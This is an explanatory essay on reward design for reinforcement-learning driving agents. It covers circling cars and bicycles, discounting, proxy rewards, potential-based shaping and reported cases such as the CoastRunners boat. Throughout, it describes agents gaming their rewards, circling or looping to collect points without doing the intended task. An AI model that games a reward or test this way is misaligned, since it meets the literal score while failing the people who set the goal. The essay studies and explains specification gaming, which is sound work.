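# Rewarding speed in simulated driving: why agents learn to circle, and how driving rewards are chosen

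## How a driving agent is trained by reward

A designer puts a car in a driving simulator and rewards the program controlling it based only on speed. The program learns to spin the car in circles, which earns the reward even though the car never goes anywhere.

The example comes from a brief report about an agent in Udacity's self-driving-car simulator. The behavior requires only ordinary reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

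Researchers call the learning program the agent. In this example, it controls the steering and throttle of a simulated car. The simulation runs in short steps. At each step, the agent receives the state, a description of the situation, such as the car's position, heading, speed and distance from the edges of the road. It then picks an action, here a steering angle and a throttle setting. The simulator works out where the car is a moment later and sends back a new state and a single number, the reward. Many agents receive an incomplete description. *Problem and Setup*, a builder's log of training a small robot car, describes an agent that steered ten times a second using only the picture from one camera and a history of its own past actions.

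The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In current work the policy is usually a neural network that turns a state into probabilities over actions. An untrained network steers more or less at random, and training adjusts it so that actions that tend to lead to more reward become more likely. The reward function, the formula that computes the reward at each step, is the agent's only source of information about what the designer wants the car to do.

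One training drive is called an episode. The designer also defines the termination conditions that end it, such as arrival, a crash, leaving the road or reaching a time limit. The simulator then puts the car back at a starting point and begins the next episode.

The agent does not try to maximise the reward of the present step. It tries to maximise the return, which adds up the rewards of a whole drive and usually counts later ones for less:

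G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, T is the last step, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number below 1. Each reward is multiplied by γ one more time than the reward before it, so later rewards count for less. The same policy can produce different drives, so training aims to maximize the average return over all of them.

Suppose the reward is the car's speed in metres per second and γ is 0.9. To keep the sum short, each step lasts two seconds, which is far longer than in a practical simulator. The car pulls away and settles at 6 metres per second.

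| Step | Speed = reward | Weight | Contribution to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.9 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.81 | 4.86 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.729 | 4.37 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.6561 | 3.94 |

The return is 18.77, and the car covers 48 metres in those ten seconds. It could drive that distance along the road to its destination, or once around a circle with a radius of just under eight metres, ending where it started. Every row of the table and the return would be the same in both cases.

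So far, driving straight and circling earn the same return. But suppose the road bends after the third step, and the agent has not yet learned to follow bends. The car that drives straight hits a wall, the episode terminates, and its return stops at 10.46. The circling car still gets 18.77. Circling earns more even though the designer wrote no penalty for crashing, because termination removes the reward the other car would have earned for its speed on later steps.

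The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less, though few people care less about the end of a car journey than about its beginning. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and argued that a task with a natural end is generally best stated without discounting. Nearly all the papers used discounting anyway, because it helps deep neural networks learn. So designers often choose γ to suit the learning method rather than to express what they want from a drive, but it still affects which policy the agent learns.

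### Why designers reward every step

The reward that most directly reflects the goal of a drive would be given once, at the end, and only if the car has arrived safely. But an agent would struggle to learn from it. A car that steers at random almost never arrives, so nearly every attempt would earn zero, and the agent could not tell a slightly better policy from a slightly worse one. If the car did arrive after ten minutes, at ten decisions a second, it would have made some 6,000 decisions before receiving any reward. Working out which of them deserve the credit is called the credit assignment problem. Knox and colleagues name it as a particular difficulty of driving, where much of the value of a trip depends on how it ends.

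Discounting makes this worse. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), which trains a driving policy from recorded data, uses steps of a tenth of a second and a discount factor γ of 0.99. With those values, a reward one minute away counts for about a quarter of one per cent as much as an immediate one.

The same difficulty arises wherever success is rare. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, describes it in NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface. A program can easily detect success, but agents succeed so rarely that rewarding only success gives them nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which also rises when they kill monsters, collect gold or descend. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on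 the early levels and killed monsters over and over. Dharna and colleagues still consider such substitute rewards often unavoidable, because the real objective may be achieved too rarely to learn from or be too hard to write down, and driving has both problems.

Designers therefore tend to prefer dense rewards, which arrive at every step or nearly so, over sparse ones, which arrive only at certain events. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) argues that without dense rewards an agent will often fail to discover a distant goal within a practical training budget. Dense rewards are well established in driving research. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, sorts published reward terms by purpose and density, and the dense ones include penalties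 for jerky motion and for closeness to obstacles. Many such terms are reward shaping, which is extra reward that guides learning but is not itself part of the desired outcome.

Speed is an excellent learning signal. The simulator provides its exact value, it responds to the throttle almost at once, and even an untrained agent gets some reward for it in the first seconds of the first episode. Speed is also a reasonable choice because it is related to the purpose of driving, since a car must move to reach its destination.

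### What speed leaves out

Knox and colleagues list many factors that affect how good a drive is: progress to the destination, time spent, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and the passengers' experience. They also include the effects on everyone outside the car, including pedestrians, cyclists, people in other vehicles and the authority that maintains the road. How much weight each factor should get depends on whose interests count, and may differ between regions or between a taxi firm and a private owner.

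Speed is a useful measure of only one item, the time spent, and only if the car is heading to a destination. It gives no information about most of the others, and rewarding it works against some of them, because a faster car hits harder. When a reward function leaves out an item such as red lights, the agent gains nothing by stopping at them and loses nothing by running them, so it has no reason to learn about them.

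Recent driving rewards are seldom based on speed alone. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has four terms: distance gained along the lane, speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, a penalty for straying from the centre of the lane, and a final reward for completing the route or penalty for crashing or leaving the road. The speed term counts only while the car is travelling in the correct direction, so a circling car would receive it for roughly half of each lap. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) rewards only the part of the car's velocity that points towards its goal. Over a full circle, this reward adds up to about zero, because the car loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. *Beyond Policy Support* rewards progress along the planned route, but only up to the distance the speed limit allows, and scales the result down for poor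 safety or comfort.

One experiment gives a rough idea of how much each part of the reward matters. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) trained a driving policy on different groups of reward terms and scored the results with a composite measure of driving quality. The policy scored 72.0 with safety terms alone, 82.4 with a progress term added, and 85.3 with comfort added as well. Some improvement was to be expected because the composite measure includes progress and comfort, and the scores don't show whether that measure captures good driving. They do suggest that training on safety alone is not enough. The reward should include progress, but it is hard to decide how to measure it.

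### Proxy rewards, reward hacking and degenerate policies

Speed in the opening example is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that the designer rewards in place of what they want. Researchers often represent what the designer wants as a second reward function, the true reward, even when nobody can write that function down. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) briefly defines reward hacking as performing well according to the proxy and poorly according to the true reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term in their title, *Specification gaming*, for behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Both terms apply to the circling car.

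"Poorly" is vague, and attempts to define it more precisely differ. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues proposed calling a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Speed meets this condition because it ranks a car that circles at 6 metres per second above one that drives to the shops at 5. But the condition is easy to meet, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* objects that meeting it does not show whether the trained policy will be any good. The misranked policies may be very different from any the agent learns.

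Laidlaw and colleagues give a stricter definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of some reference policy. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it then does worse than the reference policy by the true reward. If the reference policy is an ordinary careful driver, speed meets the first condition, because faster trips mostly do get people to their destinations sooner. But the policy that maximises speed may circle in a car park for ever, which is worse than ordinary careful driving. This definition seems more useful for driving because it explains why rewarding speed is tempting. The correlation holds among drivers who are already trying to get somewhere, and an agent trained to maximise speed need not behave like them.

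A degenerate policy repeats some trivial behaviour, such as circling or standing still, instead of doing the task. The term describes what the car does without implying a cause.

### Wrong reward or failed learning

There are two quite different reasons why a trained car might drive badly, and people who see only the car can easily confuse them.

If the reward function gives the bad behaviour a higher return than the intended one, an agent that learns the bad behaviour has learned correctly. The builder in *Problem and Setup* saw the robot car first learn to drive in tight circles, and called this "correct given the problem statement", though not what he was looking for. He changed the problem statement by adding a small penalty that kept growing unless the robot drove straight. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to the specification, not the learning algorithm. They add that a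 flawed reward can do more damage as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weak one misses. Knox and colleagues object that "reward hacking" is an unfair name, because it blames the agent for correctly optimising a reward that someone else got wrong.

An agent may also drive badly when its reward function ranks good driving highest, because training never reached it. The usual example is a car that stays parked. If collisions carry a heavy penalty and the half-trained policy crashes whenever it sets off, staying parked gives a higher return. The agent learns to stay parked, gathers no more experience of driving, and never becomes good enough to get a higher return by driving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or beginning with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

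A designer can tell whether bad driving comes from the reward or from the learning by comparing the return of the drive the car made with the return of the drive it should have made, using the same reward function, discount factor and termination rules for both. The reward is at fault if the bad drive scores higher, and the learning is at fault if it scores lower. The comparison has to account for the surroundings as well as the reward formula, since circling that earns a high return in an open car park may end against a kerb in a narrow street. Readers of a published result often cannot make this comparison. Most of the shaped-reward papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail compared policies on measures other than return, which hid how far faults such as frequent collisions came from the reward and how far from imperfect optimisation.

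Reward is easier to separate from intended performance in small artificial worlds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each test environment a reward that the agent sees and a performance function that it never sees. A problem is one of specification if the two differ, and one of robustness if they match but the agent still does badly. Nobody has a hidden performance function for driving in a city, and Knox and colleagues could not find research on how to measure how well a driving objective matches the interests of the people it affects.

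The division is also less clear than it looks. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy-gradient training, in which the algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the policy to raise its average reward. It finds that training can stay near a bad option for a long time if that option's reward is above the policy's current average but below the best available. Suppose random lurching earns 5, circling earns 60 and proper driving earns 100. The reward function ranks these correctly, and an agent that explored everything would drive properly, but a car that progressed from lurching to circling could plausibly keep circling for a long time. This is an analogy, because the paper's result concerns single outputs and not ten-minute drives. More training might eventually fix the problem, but no amount would help if circling earned 100 and driving 60.

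## The circling bicycle and the theory of safe reward shaping, 1998 to 1999

Long before a car circled in Udacity's simulator, an agent in Copenhagen learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set out to train an agent to balance the bicycle and then ride it to a distant goal. Balancing is hard to learn on its own, and an agent that keeps falling off never reaches the goal, so it can't learn where the goal is. They therefore used reward shaping, an idea borrowed from behavioural psychology.

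Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* used the same bicycle and described its balancing task in detail. At each step the agent receives the angle of the handlebars and how fast it is changing, along with the angle of the bicycle's lean and the velocity and acceleration of that lean. The agent then chooses one of nine combinations of how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight to one side. The reward is −1 when the bicycle falls and 0 at every other step. Training succeeds when the agent stays upright for 1,000 seconds, in which time it covers 2.8 kilometres.

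The margin for error is small. *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm* (Martin, 2003) tests a different learning method on a version of the task in which the bicycle counts as fallen once it leans more than 12 degrees. Random disturbances to the rider's position keep the agent from memorising a sequence of moves. A rider who does nothing stays up for an average of 1.74 seconds.

Randløv and Alstrøm's agent learned by Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that estimates the expected return from taking a given action in a given state. These estimates are called Q-values. After each step, the algorithm adds the reward it received to the discounted Q-value of the next state and action, then moves its estimate for the previous state and action part of the way towards that sum. The parameter λ (lambda) controls how far each correction spreads back to earlier steps. This matters on a bicycle because the push that causes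 a fall comes some time before the fall.

A reward of −1 for falling gives the agent no reason to ride in any particular direction. To get it to a goal a kilometre away, Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards the goal. In their first experiments they did not punish the agent for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They pointed out that the reward function rewarded this behaviour, and that riding a bicycle in circles of a certain size is physically very stable.

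Retellings of the story often misstate where the bicycle circled. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on how a different AI anecdote changed through retelling, the bicycle circles "around the goal". Klassen (2016) quotes the original passage directly in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, and there the circles are "around the starting point". The geometry also counts against the later version, because a bicycle riding in a circle centred on the goal never gets closer to it and so earns nothing for approaching.

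Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a different reward. The designer adds a reward for balancing, and the agent goes in circles because balancing earns a high reward and turning towards the goal is risky. That could also happen, but it is a different fault, and punishing the agent for riding away from the goal would not remove the reward for balancing.

### What a lap is worth

Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away, and the agent earns one point for every metre it moves closer to the goal but loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points and ends the episode. If the agent instead rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets 60 metres closer to the goal on one half of each lap and 60 metres further away on the other, so it earns 60 points per lap.

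After 17 laps the agent has 1,020 points, more than it would have earned by reaching the goal, and it can keep circling. A bonus for arrival does not solve the problem, because an extra 10,000 points at the goal only raises the number of laps needed to beat arriving from 17 to 184.

Penalising retreat solves the problem if the penalty is large enough. If the agent loses half a point for every metre it retreats, a lap still earns 30 points, and 34 laps earn more than the 1,000 points for riding to the goal. If it loses a full point, the penalty cancels the reward for approaching, and a lap earns nothing. *Mining the Long Tail* relies on the same cancellation in its reward for velocity towards the goal.

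If the penalty for moving away from the goal is larger than the reward for moving toward it, the agent may avoid a necessary detour. Suppose the only bridge to the goal is 100 metres behind the start, and the agent earns one point for each metre it moves toward the goal. With a penalty of one point per metre, it loses 100 points on the way to the bridge and regains them on the way back, so the detour doesn't change its total. With a penalty of two points per metre, it loses 200 and regains 100. If the detour is long enough, the agent does better by staying where it is.

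These sums show that the reward function was faulty, but they do not fully explain why the bicycle circled near the start. A lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius is about 188 metres long and earns 60 points, or roughly a third of a point per metre, while riding straight to the goal earns a full point per metre. An agent that maximised this reward well would therefore ride most of the way to the goal and start circling only when it was about to arrive and stop earning points. Circling around the start is a poor policy even under the faulty reward, unless riding straight is much more likely to end in a fall.

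Discounting also suggests that learning failed. Randløv used a γ of 0.99 for the balancing task, and Martin's simulator ran in steps of a hundredth of a second. With those settings, a reward ten seconds away counts for less than 0.01% of an immediate one, and a single lap at the bicycle's speed takes over a minute. If the goal-seeking agent had similar settings, it cannot have been weighing 17 laps against an arrival. More likely, it could barely balance, settled into a stable turn, and found that the turn brought some reward and no falls. The bicycle probably circled both because the reward was wrong and because learning failed.

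With later training, the agent did reach the goal. Martin reports that it took 1,700 episodes to ride stably and 4,200 to reach the goal for the first time. Even then, it tended to ride in circles that drifted towards the goal, covering about 7 kilometres to get 1 kilometre away. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, described the trained controller's riding as "rather drunken".

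The bicycle could reach the goal without this circling. Martin generated simple random policies, each a weighted sum of the state variables, and found that about one in 200 rode consistently to the goal. Over half of those took a path within 1 per cent of the length of the best reported solutions. Martin's explanation is that good policies for this task are simple, but the returns that an algorithm like Sarsa has to estimate are complicated. The leftover circling therefore looks more like a learning problem than the first circles did.

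### Potential-based shaping

Subtracting a point for each metre the agent retreats works because the agent's total then depends only on where it starts and finishes. A year after the bicycle paper, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) turned this into a general rule for adding rewards without changing which policies are best.

The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. It can be any function of the state, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus a shaping reward:

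F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential works much like height on a hill. A walker who returns to the starting point has climbed as far as they have descended, whatever the route.

Klassen's slides give a small example without discounting. Four positions stand in a row, with the goal beyond the last. The agent loses 1 point for each step between positions and earns 100 for the final step to the goal. To encourage the agent, the designer adds 3 points for each step to the right between positions. The table compares this bonus with a potential that rises by 3 from each position to the next.

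| Extra reward | One step right and one back | Straight from the first position to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 97 |
| +3 for each step right | +1 | 106 |
| +3 for each step right, −3 for each step left | −2 | 106 |

An agent that shuttles between two positions earns a point per round trip with the one-sided bonus, and after 107 round trips it has scored more than an agent that takes the direct route. With the potential, it loses 2 points per round trip, as it did before the designer added anything.

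Discounting makes the factor γ in the formula necessary. Suppose γ shrinks rewards by 1 per cent per second, and the designer uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). On a 30-metre circle, the bicycle approaches the goal for about 34 seconds and then retreats for 34 seconds. Because the penalties for retreating come later, they count for only about 71 per cent as much as the rewards for approaching, so a lap that begins with the approach still yields a net positive reward.

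With γ in its proper place the sum cancels exactly. Over three steps, starting from s₀, the discounted shaping rewards are:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, making this a telescoping sum. Over T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the drive goes on indefinitely and the potential stays within fixed limits, the first term approaches zero. The shaping has then changed the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so a policy that was 5 points better than another before shaping is still 5 points better.

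The proof in Klassen's slides reaches the same result one action at a time. Write Q*(s, a) for the highest average return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

E means the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right gives:

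Q̂(s, a) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for the same task with the shaping reward added, so Q̂ gives the best returns in the shaped task. These returns differ from the original ones only by Φ(s), which is the same for every action available in s, so the best action doesn't change. The same identity holds for any fixed policy. This is useful because training rarely finds the best policy, and a policy within 5 points of the best in the shaped task is also within 5 points of the best in the original.

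Ng and colleagues used the result to explain some well-known failures. In one, which they credited to David Andre and Astro Teller, a soccer robot received extra reward for touching the ball, so it learned to get to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as often as possible. Like the bicycle, the robot had found a short loop that earned reward on every pass. A potential that is higher when the robot has the ball would add reward when it gained the ball and subtract the same amount when it lost it, so vibrating would earn nothing extra. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, a boat circled to hit the same targets repeatedly, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to shaping that was not potential-based.

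### Is the condition necessary?

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a potential-based term, is always safe. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other change *may* make a bad policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task.

A rough argument for tasks without discounting shows why. If a shaping reward does not come from a potential, there are two routes between the same two states that collect different totals of it, say 10 points apart. There is also a task in which the route with less shaping is better by 5 points before shaping is added. In that task, which may not be the one the designer is working on, the shaping makes the worse route score higher.

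Martin's bicycle reward was not potential-based. It fell with the square of the angle between the bicycle's heading and the goal, and with ten times the square of the lean. A circling bicycle therefore loses reward for facing the wrong way on every lap and never regains it. Yet after 40 to 60 falls and one successful ride, Martin's agent rode directly to the goal in close to the shortest possible time. A designer who knows the task can therefore use a reward that is not potential-based and still get the intended behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theory by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

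### What the theorem leaves to the designer

When there is no discounting, the theory assumes that every drive eventually reaches one shared final state, and Klassen notes that this state's potential should be zero. A crash and an arrival then have the same final potential. A programmer who computes potential from the car's position can easily miss this. Suppose that potential is metres of progress and a crash subtracts 100 points. A car that drives 300 metres and crashes keeps 300 points of shaping and finishes with 200, while a parked car has 0. If the last step resets the potential to zero, the crashing car loses those 300 points and finishes with −100.

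The same reset takes back the 1,000 points from a car that arrives, which is necessary to leave the original task unchanged. In the earlier bicycle sums, the agent kept its 1,000 points for arriving, so the penalty for retreat both removed the gain from circling and introduced a preference for finishing near the goal. Strict potential-based shaping only removes the gain from circling. If the original reward is just −1 for falling, a bicycle that circles safely forever and one that reaches the goal both score zero, and they still tie after shaping. The designer has to add a reason to arrive, such as a reward at the goal or a penalty for each second on the road.

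The same limit applies to a car with a speed reward. If circling at speed earns more than driving to the destination, it will still earn more, by the same margin, after a potential-based reward for progress is added. Such a reward preserves the original reward's ranking of policies, even a bad one, so it could not by itself have prevented the near-universal flaws that Knox and colleagues later found in driving rewards.

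Potential-based shaping also doesn't guarantee faster learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several algorithms that learn Q-values, adding potential-based shaping has the same effect on every update as starting with Q-values set from the potential. The shaping is therefore a first guess about how good each state is. A good guess saves the agent a lot of exploration, but the agent has to unlearn a bad one. For example, if the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, it will draw a car into a dead end that points toward the goal, and the agent must learn from experience to back out.

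The ideal potential would be the best return available from each state, because the agent would then need to look only one step ahead. But a designer who knew those returns would have little left to learn, so Ng and colleagues tried estimates. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid from corner to corner and lost 1 point per step. Each attempted move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and was random otherwise. They estimated the remaining penalty as the number of squares left divided by 0.8. For a version in which the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, the potential also depended on how many it had collected. The state therefore had to include that count, because a potential can only reward progress that the state records.

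Cook's bicycle experiments show how hard it can be to choose the original reward. At every step, his controller used the simulator to test a push to the left, a push to the right and no push. It simulated each option with no further steering until the bicycle crashed, then picked the action that scored best. When Cook rewarded staying upright, the bicycle nearly stopped and kept its balance by spinning its handlebars in circles. When he rewarded speed, it swerved from side to side, because each swerve made it briefly faster. When he rewarded riding in a straight line, it rode straight but fell over at once, since staying up would have meant turning. None of these rewards was a shaping term added to a sound objective, so making them potential-based would not have helped.

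Cook could have tried weighted combinations, but he remarked that the question would then be how long the designers took to learn to program the controller. Instead, he wrote the steering rule by hand. One artificial neuron calculated how far the bicycle should lean to reach the desired heading, and another calculated how hard to push the handlebars to get that lean. The bicycle followed waypoints well enough to write words with its track.

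## Reports of vehicles that learned to circle, 2016 to 2019

The story of the speed-rewarded car in Udacity's simulator depends on a single line in Gwern Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Branwen found no original source for another AI anecdote and recommended telling true stories instead. The essay ends with a list of candidates, including the Udacity car, which Branwen credits to "Matt Kelcey", presumably Mat Kelcey, a programmer who wrote about training simulated robots.

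No reward formula, code or paper for the experiment has turned up, so it is unclear whether the reward counted speed in every direction, whether leaving the road ended the episode, or how long the agent trained. Without those details, nobody can tell whether the reward or the learning caused the circling.

Victoria Krakovna's list of specification gaming cases doesn't help either, because the Udacity car is missing from a stored copy, git.nicholasjohnson.ch's *Specification Gaming Examples*. Of the copy's about sixty entries, nine, including the Danish bicycle, cite Branwen's page as the place where the compilers found them. The list has a column for the original source, and the compilers may have left the car out because it lacks one, although they accepted a tweet as the source for another case.

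The report may still be true, since the behaviour is plausible and Kelcey certainly trained driving agents. But the line is good evidence only that such behaviour can happen, and the better-documented cases are rather different.

### Kelcey's drivebot

*Learning to do laps with reinforcement learning and neural nets* (Kelcey, February 2016) described a simulated robot called drivebot that had to drive around a walled track. Its three sonars measured the distance to the nearest wall ahead, to the left and to the right. At each step it could move forward, or rotate in place to the left or right. A forward step earned +1 if the robot moved freely and −1 if it hit a wall, and turning earned 0. Each episode began at a random place and lasted up to 1,000 steps, but ended early if the robot went 30 steps without a positive reward.

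Kelcey first wrote a rule by hand that moved the vehicle forward if the forward sonar had the longest reading and otherwise turned it towards the side with the longest reading. He then tried Q-learning, which learns Q-values, the kind of estimates the bicycle agent used, and picks the action with the highest Q-value. The simplest version stored them in a table with one row for each sonar that might have the longest reading. It learned the same behaviour as the handwritten rule in about ten episodes.

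The problem began when he replaced the table with a small neural network that received the three distances directly. The network never turned left in more than 100,000 steps.

| Controller | Forward, clear | Forward, hit wall | Right turns | Left turns | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rule | 47,327 | 36 | 10,343 | 8,866 | 0.71 |
| Q-learning with a table | 52,162 | 221 | 10,399 | 7,473 | 0.74 |
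| Neural network | 62,644 | 6,217 | 36,530 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Network with more exploration, last 200 episodes | 45,789 | 4,596 | 33,986 | 558 | 0.49 |
| Network with target network and replay | 116,850 | 1,681 | 18,594 | 18,418 | 0.74 |

The counts leave out steps that Kelcey marked as noise, where the simulator fell out of sync with the robot's commands and, for example, gave a turn the reward for an earlier forward step. The averages are calculated from the remaining counts.

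Kelcey describes the robot as making 180-degree turns all the time, so it seems to have driven along a stretch of track, turned round to the right and driven back. Strictly speaking, it did not circle. Spinning on the spot would have earned nothing and ended the episode after 30 steps.

The averages suggest that learning was at fault, because the reward function scored ordinary driving higher than what the network was doing. Over a full episode of 1,000 steps, the right-turning network would earn about 540 points at its average rate, while the table would earn about 740 under the same reward.

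Kelcey first tried more exploration. For a couple of hundred episodes the robot chose its actions almost at random, then gradually shifted towards those with the highest estimates. It drove forward more and scored better for a while, but then went back to turning right. Inexperience with left turns seems unlikely to be the only problem, since the robot had made thousands of them by then.

Kelcey found two problems in the training method. Q-learning adjusts the estimate for one state towards a target that depends on the estimate for the next state. When one network supplies both estimates, each adjustment also moves the target. He therefore computed the targets with a separate copy of the network, called a target network, which he updated only occasionally. The other problem was that the network learned from steps in the order they happened, so each example closely resembled the one before.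 Experience replay fixes this by storing past steps and training on them in random order.

With both changes, the robot turned left and right about equally often, and its average reward rose to 0.74. Kelcey did not test the changes separately, and replay also supplied examples much faster than live driving, at 1,000 a second, so it is hard to say which part of the fix mattered most. But he did not change the reward, so the result shows that the robot could learn to drive without a new one.

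The reward still had a weakness because the robot received it for any forward movement, in either direction along the track. A robot that drove up and down a long straight could have earned nearly as much as one that did laps. Kelcey noticed that the reward included no heavy penalty for going backwards, and he planned to try rewarding the robot only at certain points on the track. He also put the drivebot code on GitHub, with tools for using one policy's recorded drives to train another, so other people can repeat the experiment, which they can't do with the Udacity car.

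### The boat in the lagoon

The best-known circling vehicle is a boat in the video game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, explains why it circled. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course, although most players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect this aim well enough and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

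The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

The comparison with humans has limited value, because people who play a racing game may be trying to win the race rather than collect points. More usefully, Clark and Amodei report that circling earned the agent more than it could have earned by completing the course normally. By that test, the reward was wrong, and the agent optimised it at least well enough to outscore the intended behaviour.

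The boat was rewarded for hitting targets, not for speed. It needed to move only fast enough to meet the targets, and part of its strategy was to wait for them to reappear. If each target had given points only once, circling in the lagoon would have earned nothing after the first lap, but the game's designers had no reason to score it that way.

Clark and Amodei suggested remedies but did not report testing them on the boat. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the course. People could rate its episodes, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. Or an agent could train on many games and infer that the goal of a race is usually to finish. They were wary of this last remedy because an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might also treat leaving the road as a minor fault in a setting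 where it was much more serious.

### A robot that could not change speed

A small camera-guided robot car learned to drive in tight circles in its builder's apartment, even though its reward did not depend on speed. The robot drove at a fixed speed of about 40 centimetres per second, and the agent controlled only the steering. The agent received a penalty for each collision, which an accelerometer detected, and a reward of zero otherwise.

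Zero was therefore the highest possible return. A robot could achieve it by circling forever in a clear patch of floor or by touring the whole apartment without touching anything, but circling was easier to learn and needed no skill at avoiding furniture. A speed reward would not have helped, since every policy would have received the same amount at each step.

The builder penalised the robot for going too long without driving straight, and limited how far the steering angle could change between consecutive camera images. He also applied the collision penalty to the last few images before each impact, to give the agent more examples of what to avoid. He admitted that this was not entirely correct, but it worked at the robot's low speed.

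The repair probably stopped the tight circles. Afterwards the robot steered smoothly and tended to drive straight for longer, but the builder could not measure a consistent improvement in how long it drove without a collision, because the result depended heavily on where in the apartment it started. The robot also failed to avoid obstacles it had not seen before, and changes in daylight disrupted its driving.

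### A speed threshold meant to prevent circling

A pythonprogramming.net tutorial that used the CARLA simulator presented rewarding speed as a way to stop cars from circling. In *Reinforcement Learning Environment*, the part of the tutorial that sets out the reward, the agent always drives at full throttle and can steer straight, hard left or hard right. It receives +1 for each frame at 50 km/h or more, −1 for each slower frame, and −200 for a collision, which ends the episode.

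The author explained that the threshold was meant to stop the agent from learning to drive in a tight circle. This makes physical sense, because at 50 km/h (nearly 14 metres per second), a car whose tyres can supply a sideways force equal to its weight can't hold a circle with a radius smaller than about 20 metres. That circle is too wide for most streets but would fit in a large open area. The code measures speed without regard to direction, so a car circling there could still earn the full reward.

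In the accompanying video, the author warns that agents might drive in circles indefinitely and calls this "one of the things that we discovered", according to machine-made captions on VoiceTube, a site that captions online videos. He gives it as a reason to cap the length of an episode, here at ten seconds. At 50 km/h, a car takes about nine seconds to lap a circle with a 20-metre radius, so it could hardly have finished one lap in an episode. The remark is first-hand evidence of circling in a car simulator, but the author doesn't describe the reward that produced it. That reward presumably predates the threshold.

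*Longer-term model results* describes the later training, which the tutorial's author did with Daniel Kukiela. The agents repeated one action constantly once the program stopped adding random ones. The write-up does not mention circling, so it is an inference that some of these agents circled. A car that held the steering hard left at full throttle would presumably go round until it skidded or hit something, while one that repeated "straight" would soon crash at a bend.

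The evidence suggests that the agents failed to learn. The network's estimates of future reward grew out of control, which Kukiela and his co-author blamed on a crash penalty 200 times as large as any other reward. When they cut the penalty to −1, the estimates stabilized, but the agents kept repeating one action. Adding the car's speed to the network's inputs helped a little. They got their best agent after then replacing the network, which had about 23 million adjustable parameters, with one that had about 3 million.

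Even that agent took 125 hours to train. Its average reward rose fairly steadily, then fell slightly near the end, and the authors suspected that it needed more time. They do not report whether it had stopped repeating itself. Adding braking to the available actions didn't help, and neither did training in several simulated cities.

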